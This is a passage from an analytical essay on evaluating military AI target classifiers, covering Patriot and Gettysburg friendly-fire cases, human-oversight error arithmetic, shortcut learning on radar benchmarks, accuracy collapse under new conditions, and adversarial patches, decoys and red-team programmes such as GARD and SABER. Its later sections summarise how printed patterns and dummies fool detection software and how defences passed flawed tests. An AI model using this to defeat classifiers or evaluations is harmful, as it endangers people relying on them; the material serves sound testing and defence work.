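The Defense Science Board (2005) examined three incidents together. In the second, a Patriot battery shot down an American fighter that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, bringing the number of airmen killed to three. In the third, according to Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar. The Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In about 30 days of war, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights, or more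 than 4,000 flights for each missile.

The Board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so two wrongful shootdowns amount to an error rate of about one in a million or less. Testing the classifier alone could hardly have established a rate that low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent observations without an error.

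Testers had found one of the main weaknesses, however. The Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on earlier exercises and tests in the region, in which the system positively identified too few aircraft. But neither the Board nor the British inquiry mentions a trial that combined a failed IFF, an isolated battery and a friendly aircraft descending like a missile.

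The Patriot did well at its main task, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success. This record supports limiting the classifier more than it supports blaming bad software alone, because the same automatic protocol that worked against its intended targets failed when many friendly aircraft were flying. The Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

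### Later mistakes with people in charge

Human control did not prevent the cruiser USS Gettysburg from shooting down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024, when its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Gettysburg also fired at another Super Hornet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's finding that the sailors on watch did not know their identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working. The data link was also unreliable, an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and some people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. It is not publicly known whether any of the ship's classification software used machine learning.

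Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed the captain's decision, which they judged wrong given all the information available. But much of that information had not reached the people who needed it. The Navy also found the IFF problem on other ships, where a sailor could have misread a screen in the same way.

The 2026 war with Iran has brought more cases, with less public detail. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March local time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew survived. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti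 fighter was probably responsible. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that Iranian pilots later claimed their own low-tech raid had caused the confusion, but they said so on Iranian state television and had reason to boast.

A preliminary military investigation found that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The pilot survived. Newsday's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has stopped using "friendly fire" and will call such events "incorrect targeting". Before the confirmation, an unnamed official told reporters that crews defending ships fly close to drones and missiles, so "it's hard to tell what's what", and that near misses were common, according to IBTimes UK's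 *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions AI or explains what the shooter thought the target was, so they can't show whether people trust classifiers too much. But they show that people, the proposed backup, make deadly identification errors even when no classifier is involved.

### What experiments show about AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite good reason to doubt it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an answer because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested for both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and received advice that they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little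 knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course might make oversight worse.

Soldiers may differ from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the public with people from the US Military Academy. Participants decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own side or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In each of ten rounds, they give their own answer, see a recommendation from a supposed AI system or analyst with high or low confidence, and then keep or change their answer. A control group gets no recommendation. The researchers randomly vary whether the advice is right, so they can count how often good advice corrects people and bad advice misleads them.

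Both matter in the field, because an operator can also spoil a correct answer. Let e be the classifier's error rate, c the share of its errors that the operator catches and w the share of its correct answers that the operator wrongly overturns. The error rate of the pair is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

With e at 5%, c at 60% and w at 3%, this comes to 4.85%. The operator catches most of the classifier's mistakes but barely improves the result, because for every error there are 19 correct answers that the operator might wrongly overrule. This is a reason to worry about operators' distrust of the computer, which Cruz and colleagues list among the hazards of using AI in missile defence.

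These experiments probably overstate how well operators catch a classifier's errors. If the 2026 researchers gave right and wrong advice equally often, participants had a strong reason to stay alert. A crew whose classifier errs once in a thousand objects gets very little practice at catching errors. The participants also weren't facing a missile that might kill them within a minute. Richard and colleagues warn against assuming that oversight works merely because an operator is present. The town in the example would have to measure c and w with its own crews, by inserting wrong labels into realistic drills.

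### The same data and too little time

Critics of this approach have a strong reply. An operator who sees only what the classifier sees adds little independent evidence. In Weiner and Rocklin's bell-curve model, suppose the classifier and the operator each separate armed drones from decoys with the same k, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores gives a combined separation of

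k√(2/(1 + ρ))

With k at 2 and independent errors, the pair matches the two sensors in the earlier example, which cut the error rate from 16% to 8%. If ρ is 0.8 because both are working from the same blurred thermal image, the pair's error rate is still nearly 15%. Sometimes the operator has even less to go on. MIT Technology Review describes how the Patriot's computers displayed their conclusions as icons on a screen, and an operator can't tell from an icon that the rules behind it are too broad.

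The best answer to this objection is to give the operator different information. A call from someone who can hear the drone's engine, a list of friendly flights or a second camera at another angle would all lower ρ. A working IFF reply would have saved the Tornado no matter who was watching the screen. Much of what people call human oversight therefore depends on sensors and radios, and a commander who adds a person without adding either improves it very little.

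The other objection is delay. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres in 30 seconds, and most crews can wait that long. A cruise missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 250 metres a second arrives in 100 seconds, so a 30-second delay uses nearly a third of the time available. If the object over Kuwait had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited to be sure might have died.

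Whether to wait depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the sky. Suppose that firing at a friendly aircraft kills two people, and that waiting leads to five deaths on average if the object is a missile. Firing at once is then better only if the probability of a missile is above 2/7, or about 29%. With nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, and each equally likely to appear on a given screen, the evidence would have to be about 1,800 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft to justify firing. In a raid with equal numbers of both, the crew should fire unless the evidence points fairly clearly to a friendly aircraft.

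A fixed rule that a person must approve every shot would therefore have made sense over Kuwait in 2003, but it could be fatal in a saturation attack. Directive 3000.09 already allows defensive weapons to select and engage targets in such attacks under an operator's supervision. The limits have to change with the situation, and somebody has to notice when it changes. An isolated battery like the one that shot down the Tornado is badly placed to notice. After the shootdowns, the Army's own briefing advised making every effort to avoid autonomous fire units.

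## Does accuracy on test data predict accuracy in the field?

A commander deciding when to rely on a classifier usually starts with its score on test data. Those who favor testing before fielding think this score can establish reliability if the test resembles the conditions of use. Those who favor limiting what the classifier decides expect it to do worse wherever conditions differ from the test. A change of season, place, sensor or viewing angle can be enough to make a classifier that tested well perform badly, and an enemy who tries to deceive it makes the problem harder.

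The best public evidence comes from radar images of vehicles. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path into a picture of the ground, even at night or through cloud. Researchers have trained classifiers on these pictures since the 1990s. Outsiders can find out which part of a picture produced a high score because the test data are public, but they can't do this for the classifiers in missile defence.

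### What the standard radar test measures

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the studies in this field still use a dataset from the 1990s called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the dataset. It contains radar images of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank, at a resolution of 0.3 metres. Under the "standard operating condition", researchers train a classifier on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

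Two degrees is a small change, and most of the public images come from the same location, so researchers also test under "extended operating conditions". In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), these include training at 17 degrees and testing at 30 or 45, testing on different versions of the T-72 and the BMP-2 troop carrier, and adding artificial noise. These tests are harder, but Liu and colleagues write that many algorithms have reached peak performance on the popular ones too.

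Buyers can also learn very little from MSTAR scores about how a classifier handles decoys. The original dataset includes a decoy object, but the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) found that the vast majority of studies leave it out. A classifier tested only on real military vehicles cannot mistake a harmless object for a threat during the test, so its 99% accuracy does not measure its false alarm rate.

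### Recognising the field instead of the tank

The radar images in MSTAR show the grass around each vehicle as well as the vehicle. If the T-72 stood on one patch of grass and a truck on another, a network could tell them apart by the patch. It would do just as well on the test images if they showed each vehicle on the same patch as in training. The details of how the Air Force collected the images aren't public, so outsiders can't say exactly why the ground differed between vehicles.

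Researchers have known about the problem for more than 20 years. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well by exploiting ground that was identical in the training and test images. Shaya also describes a later experiment in which Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the test images, which cut a classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Hiding the vehicle instead cut it to 27%, so this classifier depended on the ground almost as much as on the vehicle. When Geng and colleagues gave the test vehicles new backgrounds, accuracy dropped to between 50% and 60%.

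An image with a hole in it is unlike anything in normal training data, which might explain part of Belloni's result. Shaya avoided this problem by training separate networks on masked images and testing them on images masked in the same way. One network was given only a 16-pixel-wide frame around the edge of each picture, with the vehicle blanked out. It identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Another was given only a square containing the vehicle and got 98.5% right. A network can therefore score far above chance using either the vehicle or its surroundings, and the score alone doesn't show how much a particular network relies on each.

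### A newer and harder benchmark

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 models of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland, and on sandstone and bare soil. They varied the depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down), the frequency band and the polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves). They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

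The benchmark's standard test randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing, which puts near-copies of the same image in both sets. The radar recorded each view of a vehicle in four polarisations. For any test image, the chance that at least one of the other three polarisations of the same view went into training is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Images taken from slightly different directions add more near-copies. A high score on this split mainly shows that a network can recognise a vehicle that appeared in its training images in the same place and from almost the same position.

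The other tests hold back a whole condition. Liu and colleagues ran ten networks on each test, and the table gives the best score. The last column is a rank correlation calculated from their results. A value of 1 means the ten networks rank in the same order as on the random split, and a value near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| What changes between training and test | Best accuracy of ten networks | Rank correlation with the random split |
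|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4% | 1 |
| Frequency band | 89.2% | 0.92 |
| Polarisation | 84.6% | 0.85 |
| Depression angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43.1% | 0.92 |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 0.10 |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% | −0.24 |

If only the band or the polarisation changes, scores on the random split predict fairly well how accurate a network will be and which network will do best. If the depression angle changes, the scores are still useful for picking good networks but greatly overstate their accuracy. If the scene or the visible side of the vehicle changes, they are almost useless even for choosing between networks. ConvNeXt scored 96.0% on the random split but 16.5% in new scenes, while HDANet scored 89.1% on the random split and came first in new scenes with 33.6%. Ten networks are too few for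 precise correlations, but a buyer who chose the network with the best score on the random split would have got 19.5% in new scenes.

The harder tests also leave fewer images for training, which could explain some of the fall but not most of it. The polarisation and depression-angle tests each use between 22,000 and 25,000 training images, yet the best score is 85% on one and 43% on the other.

Another objection is that ATRNet-STAR is too hard, but its difficulty is probably about right for testing discrimination. Some of its 40 vehicles are small cars of similar size, guessing would score only 2.5%, and an analyst may not care which car it is. Pierson (2026) is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies imagery for the American government. *Sensing the Threat* explains that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank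 or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Separating a tank from a good dummy is at least as fine a distinction as telling those two tanks apart.

### Why new scenes are so hard

Shaya repeated the masking experiment on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle hidden, a network still classified 63% of images correctly on the random split, 25 times the rate expected from guessing. Recording the vehicles in several scenes had not stopped the network from using the rest of the image to identify them.

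Testing in different scenes shows how much the shortcut reduces accuracy. Shaya trained networks on images of open ground, then tested them on held-back images from the same scenes and on images of the city, factory and woodland.

| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

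Removing the background raises accuracy in new scenes by eight points, so the background there was misleading the network. But the network trained without the background still lost 64 points. One reason is that the square Shaya left visible was larger than most vehicles, so it included some ground. Liu and colleagues also point out that trees and buildings block some of the vehicle's echo and add echoes of their own. A classifier that didn't rely on the background at all would therefore probably still do badly among trees.

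Using a larger model did not help either. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network first trained for general use on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle hidden, it scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt on the two datasets, which means it had learned more from the ground. In new scenes, it got 16.8% right. Liu and colleagues got 19.5% from the same model with different training, so the low score isn't specific to Shaya's method.

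Shaya also measured the effect of viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't raise these averages. This suggests that variety alone won't prepare a classifier for an angle missing from its training data, although Shaya didn't test whether much more data would help.

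Real reference libraries have gaps for some objects and not others, which can make a classifier less accurate on the missing objects than if every object had the same gap. In one experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and the other ten had none closer than 45 degrees to it. The network correctly identified 9% of images of those ten types, compared with 22% when no type had training images at that angle. It misidentified about nine in ten images of the ten types as one of the 30 it had seen at the test angle. A user who checked only those 30 types would find 69% accuracy and might conclude that the classifier worked reasonably well at that angle. New enemy weapons are likely to be missing from libraries in this way, because nobody has had much opportunity to record them.

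Shaya suggests a simple precaution. The radar's operators know the depression angle, so software can pass an object to an analyst whenever the library's nearest image of a candidate type was taken at too different an angle. This check doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, but it can't help with a change that nobody measures, such as new armour on a familiar tank.

### Training on simulated images

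Developers can also fill gaps with simulated images, and for a foreign weapon they may have little else. Public research on how well this works relies heavily on SAMPLE, an Air Force dataset that pairs measured radar images with simulated ones of the same vehicles from the same angles. Researchers train a network on the simulated images and test it on the measured ones.

SAMPLE is a much easier test than real use would be. Its makers had detailed information about the actual vehicles and worked hard to make the simulations match, as *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) points out. The images also cover only viewing directions between 10 and 80 degrees, less than a quarter of the full circle. The match still isn't perfect. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the simulated vehicles stand on a uniformly rough surface, whose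 speckle and brightness differ noticeably from those of real ground. A network that relied on the ground in training would therefore be tested on images where the ground looks different.

*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) measures the effect of slight errors in the computer models of vehicles used to simulate training images. The researchers added measured images of other versions of the T-72 and the BMP-2 to the SAMPLE test, so the simulated versions of these two vehicles no longer matched all the real ones. The computer models were still correct for three quarters of the simulated training images. By combining several techniques that discourage a network from relying on fine details, the researchers reached at best 49% accuracy, a drop of around 41% from the original SAMPLE test. They describe even this harder test as "very favorable" compared with real use.

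An intelligence agency that has never had close access to a foreign warhead is likely to make larger errors than these in its computer model of the warhead, and a test set generated from the same model would contain the same errors.

### A classifier that was confidently wrong

In December 2021, the US Air Force disclosed that it had met a similar problem in a trial. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental target recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the algorithm was right perhaps 25% of the time, but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data,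 which implies that the program used machine learning.

Simpson's phrase could mean that the program was about 90% confident in a typical answer, or that it was confident in nine out of ten answers. Either way, it was badly calibrated, because about 75 of every 100 answers were wrong rather than the ten its confidence implied. Letting it abstain when its confidence was low would have prevented few of these errors, because its confidence rarely seemed low.

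The Air Force did not say how many images it used, what the program scored before the change, or whether the errors were missed missiles or false alarms. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders can't tell which change reduced accuracy. Air Force Times later made the claim slightly stronger by describing the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", whereas Simpson spoke of a test with data from a second sensor.

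### What is known about Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, trains neural networks to find objects in drone video and satellite images. The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. These figures describe the image-recognition models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that they don't apply to the Maven Smart System, a separate platform that combines many sources of data on one map and lets people check the models' labels.

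It is not publicly known how many images the comparison used, how clear they were, whether any showed dummy tanks, or how well soldiers did in snow. The false alarm rate is also missing, which makes the figures hard to interpret, because a program that called every vehicle a tank would correctly identify 100% of the tanks.

Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist who has since written a book on the project, told The Wire China that Maven's developers had trained their early algorithms mostly on desert footage from the Middle East. She said accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks, could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and struggled with objects in snow. Manson also said the team found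 it hard to compare algorithms with people because it had no human baseline, which is a reason for some caution about the 84% figure too.

The scores in Ukraine began to rise again after the Americans collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. This supports Pierson's argument that computer vision is mature and that American agencies are held back mainly by their own habits and by approval processes that freeze a model. But Pierson also warns that models trained on fixed datasets can quickly become obsolete, and that outputs used for targeting need validation "across sensors, conditions, and time". Pierson and the sceptics therefore disagree mainly about how soon accuracy can be restored after it falls in a new place.

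Newer public figures on accuracy are scarce. In Breaking Defense (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, said that 20 people using Maven had matched or exceeded a targeting team of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. His claim is about staffing and efficiency and includes no error rate. MeriTalk reports that NGA has accredited two imagery models, one of them part of Maven, using formal criteria and a standard model card. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* still lists matching or exceeding human performance among the agency's aims. Manson told Carnegie's podcast in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the Pentagon's experimental attack drones, though the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*).

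### How an average hides a failure

A single accuracy figure can conceal a collapse like Maven's in snow. If a share wᵢ of the test images comes from condition i, and the classifier's miss rate in that condition is mᵢ, its overall miss rate is

m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Suppose a classifier must miss no more than 5% of enemy vehicles. Testers try it on 1,000 images of such vehicles, nearly all taken between spring and autumn. The army then uses the classifier in January.

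| Condition | Miss rate | Vehicles in the test | Missed in the test | Vehicles in January | Missed in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 800 | 8 | 100 | 1 |
| Rain or dusk | 5% | 160 | 8 | 100 | 5 |
| Snow | 70% | 40 | 28 | 800 | 560 |
| All | | 1,000 | 44 (4.4%) | 1,000 | 566 (56.6%) |

The classifier passes its test and then misses more than half of the vehicles in the field, although its miss rate in each condition hasn't changed. Even if it had missed every vehicle in the snow, it would have only narrowly failed the test, with 56 misses in 1,000. A condition that makes up a share w of the test can add at most w to the overall miss rate, so a 5% requirement can't rule out total failure in any condition that supplies less than 5% of the test images.

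Reporting each condition separately solves this problem only if there are enough images of each. By the earlier calculation, each condition needs 59 vehicles with none missed, so the 40 in snow would be too few even if the classifier found them all. Testing every combination of four seasons, three sensors and five places would require 3,540 vehicles, 59 for each of the 60 combinations.

Testers can learn more from a limited dataset if they hold back whole groups of images instead of a random sample. The test then measures how well the classifier handles a condition that was absent from its training.

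| What the testers keep out of training | What the score helps to predict |
|---|---|
| Every image from one place | Accuracy on arrival somewhere new |
| Every image from one season | Accuracy in the first winter |
| Every image from one sensor | Accuracy after a change of camera or radar |
| A range of viewing angles | Accuracy on an unfamiliar flight path |
| One version of a vehicle | Accuracy on modified equipment |
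| Everything recorded after a certain date | Accuracy in the months after training |
| One whole type of object | Whether the classifier flags an unknown object or gives it a familiar name |

Testers should repeat each test with a different group held back, and report the worst result as well as the average. Shaya's background-only and vehicle-only checks would add two training runs for each test, which is little work compared with collecting new images.

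Even with a well-designed split, a few places can't represent everywhere a classifier might be used. ATRNet-STAR's test of new scenes uses 77,791 images, but they all come from one city, one factory and one woodland. As evidence of how a classifier will perform somewhere new, they are closer to three trials than to 77,791. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier would meet its standard in at least 95% of the places where an army might send it, testers would have to choose 59 of those places at random and find that it met the standard in every one.

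No programme is likely to do that. A more practical option is to run a short local trial, using a few dozen vehicles whose identity the testers know, whenever a classifier moves to a new region or season. But the trial and any retraining that follows take time. Russian tanks were already on the road to Kyiv in February 2022 when the Americans discovered that their algorithms couldn't recognise them in snow.

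## Can an evaluation represent deliberate deception?

An enemy who sets out to confuse a classifier will look for whatever works best against it, unlike the snow around Kyiv, which fell regardless of its effect on the American algorithms. Sceptics therefore doubt that any trial with decoys can support a claim about an intelligent opponent. They are right about trials in which testers use only decoys they already own. A trial can support a narrower claim if capable people have tried hard to fool the classifier and the testers have recorded how much information, time and money those people needed.

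### Average error and worst-case error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. DARPA (2019) cites an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, though a person would have recognised it easily. Researchers usually use a computer to search for the alteration that most increases the classifier's error. A dummy tank is a simpler deception and may have to fool people too, but the same mathematics describes both.

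Suppose a test contains n objects. Let xᵢ be the sensor's measurements of object i, yᵢ its true class and f(xᵢ) the classifier's answer. The loss L is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Ordinary testing measures the average loss, which is one minus the accuracy:

(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Now let S be the set of all changes that the opponent can make, and δ any one of them. The worst-case loss is

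(1/n) × Σ [largest value of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over all δ in S]

The second measure counts an object as an error if any change in S fools the classifier. If every object has such a change, a classifier can be 99% accurate by the first measure and wrong on every object by the second.

This formula lets the opponent choose a different change for every picture. Somebody who sticks a pattern on a vehicle has to choose it before knowing where the camera will be, so a fairer measure takes the largest value last:

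largest value over all δ in S of [(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)]

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared the two kinds of attack on simulated aerial images. Patterns each tuned to a single picture succeeded in all 24 test pictures, while one printable pattern designed to work on any vehicle succeeded in 10. A laboratory that reports only the first result will overstate the danger from stickers and paint.

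### What survives printing and distance

A printed pattern also has to keep working after it has been printed, photographed and processed. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Shadow, haze and rain change the printed colours further, and the pattern looks squashed when seen at an angle. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image, and any finer detail is lost. The software may then shrink or compress the image before it reaches the classifier. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, their decal succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up and 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres.

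They then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each pose with and without it, at distances that scaled up to between 12 and 49 metres. In 21 pairs of photographs within the range of heights they had simulated, the software always found the undecorated vehicle, and the decal never hid it. The zero-failure formula used earlier for classifiers works for attacks too. With 95% confidence, the decal's success rate is below

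1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%

The rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the trial can't show that printing weakened the attack, as Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge. The 21 pairs also came from only seven poses. If they count as closer to seven independent trials, the limit rises to 35%.

Results with full-size cars look more worrying. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report on three cars filmed from a height of about 40 metres in a side street and from a drone at 60 metres over a car park. (They credit their table of physical results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the trial may not be new.) In the street, patterns on the roof cut the software's average confidence that a vehicle was present to between 20% and 34% of its level without the pattern. Patterns on the ground around the car cut it to 43% in one case and 75%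 in another. In the computer tests, the ground pattern had been the more effective, reducing confidence by 86% compared with 73% for the roof pattern, so a tester who used those results to decide which attack to try outdoors would have picked the weaker one.

A ratio of averages doesn't show how often the software missed a car. Suppose confidence is normally 0.9, the software reports a car whenever confidence exceeds 0.5, and a pattern halves the average. If confidence falls to 0.45 in every frame, the software always misses the car, but if it falls to zero in half the frames and stays at 0.9 in the rest, the software misses the car only half the time. The two sites supplied 7,351 frames, but these show only three cars.

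The physical results also lack a control. Any board on a roof covers part of the car, and in Woo and Lee's computer test even a random pattern there cut confidence by 29%. Shrestha and colleagues compared each attack in their simulations with an ordinary decal of the same size. The ordinary decal accounted for half to nine tenths of the apparent success against vehicle-detection software. In one case the designed pattern succeeded 5.3% of the time and the ordinary one 4.9%.

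### Why RAND doubts the laboratory attacks

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND report, examines whether an enemy could use such attacks to hide a valuable vehicle. The researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone, with and without printed patterns, and ran three detection models on the video. Digital tests of the patterns had shown them cutting detection to nearly zero for all three models. Outdoors, the patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres). For a surveillance aircraft much farther away, the researchers estimate the pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field.

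The patterns that Woo and Lee describe still worked at 40 and 60 metres. The two results are compatible because height matters mainly by changing how many pixels cover the pattern, and the trials used different cameras, patterns and models. A height limit found in one trial therefore doesn't reliably apply to another camera.

RAND's other reasons are more practical. An enemy who could alter a sensor's pixels directly would already be inside the defender's network and could do worse things there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly concludes that, for an attacker with access, cyberattacks on AI are often more practical than mathematical ones. Ordinary concealment is often cheaper and can also fool people. A pattern designed for a camera doesn't affect a radar or a radio receiver watching the same vehicle. Once the defender discovers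 a trick, retraining may defeat it. When the researchers added simulated reflectors to vehicles in radar images, a model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56%. This was a computer experiment, and they didn't test what an enemy might try next.

Keeping the classifier's design secret gives less protection. In a test on small everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues cut a network's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it. When the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data, accuracy still fell to 18%. Secrecy does make the attacker work harder, because they have to collect data and build a substitute network to practise on.

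They also calculate that if a pattern hid the vehicle in 99% of video frames, the software would still spot it once every 3.3 seconds on average. This calculation treats successive video frames as independent, which they are not.

For discrimination, the study's main limitation is that it covers only hiding. The researchers left decoys for future work, and their most convincing objection to stickers doesn't apply to decoys. At a distance where a tank is still visible, a sticker on it shrinks to a few pixels, but a full-size dummy looks as large as the tank it copies. RAND's results are a good reason to worry less about stickers that cause misses, but they don't justify worrying less about dummies that cause false alarms.

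### Why defences passed their tests and then failed

For years, machine-learning researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples that others soon broke. Typically, a developer would add a defence, run a standard attack, see it fail and report that the classifier was robust. Many standard attacks calculate which small change to the input would increase the classifier's error fastest, then alter the input accordingly. Some defences, such as rounding the input or adding random noise, disrupt this calculation without removing the weakness. The standard attack then fails, but an attacker who knows about the defence can allow for it.

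In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted. Seven relied on this effect, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, even though the developers had tried to test them against informed attackers. Developers may find it hard to imagine how a defence they have just built could fail.

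A broken attack can make an undefended classifier look safe. Shrestha and colleagues attacked the Swin-T network and succeeded 0.5% of the time, about as often as with an ordinary decal. They noticed that the computer search for a good pattern had been getting worse instead of better, and after they repaired it, the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time. Without the repair, they could have concluded that Swin-T's design made it immune. Testers who report a failed attack should therefore show that the same attack works on something, such as an undefended classifier.

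DARPA launched its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019 to develop defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures with little relevance to security. The programme produced a virtual testbed called Armory, a library of attacks and defences, a set of images for studying physical patches, and sample defences for researchers to practise on. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the programme was due to end in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools went to the Pentagon's AI office.

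Partly because of this history, researchers now expect a developer to test a defence against attackers who know how it works, and shared tools let others repeat the test. Scoring has also improved. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which found that how well a defence locates a patch doesn't reliably predict whether the detector then works properly. But a library of attacks contains only those already published. A classifier isn't ready until it can withstand them, and even then it may still fail against someone who designs an attack specifically for it.

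### A red team with a budget

DARPA's current programme, SABER, supplies such people. The *SABER* page states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown. Nobody has publicly shown that the attacks work in battle, but the Pentagon has also lacked a good way to test whether they do.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a plan in which blue teams provide existing systems, starting with a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. A separate red team of contractors and government staff tries to make them fail with physical objects, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and adversarial examples, used alone or in combination. Each system faces four experiments over nine months. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial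 Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the organisers will vary how much the red team knows about the system, from "white-box" to "hidden-box" access. The red team can learn from each experiment but can't exchange information with the blue team. It has no preset limit on computing power, but the organisers measure how much it uses.

The programme scores the red team with a single number:

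R = 1/(aP + bT + cC)

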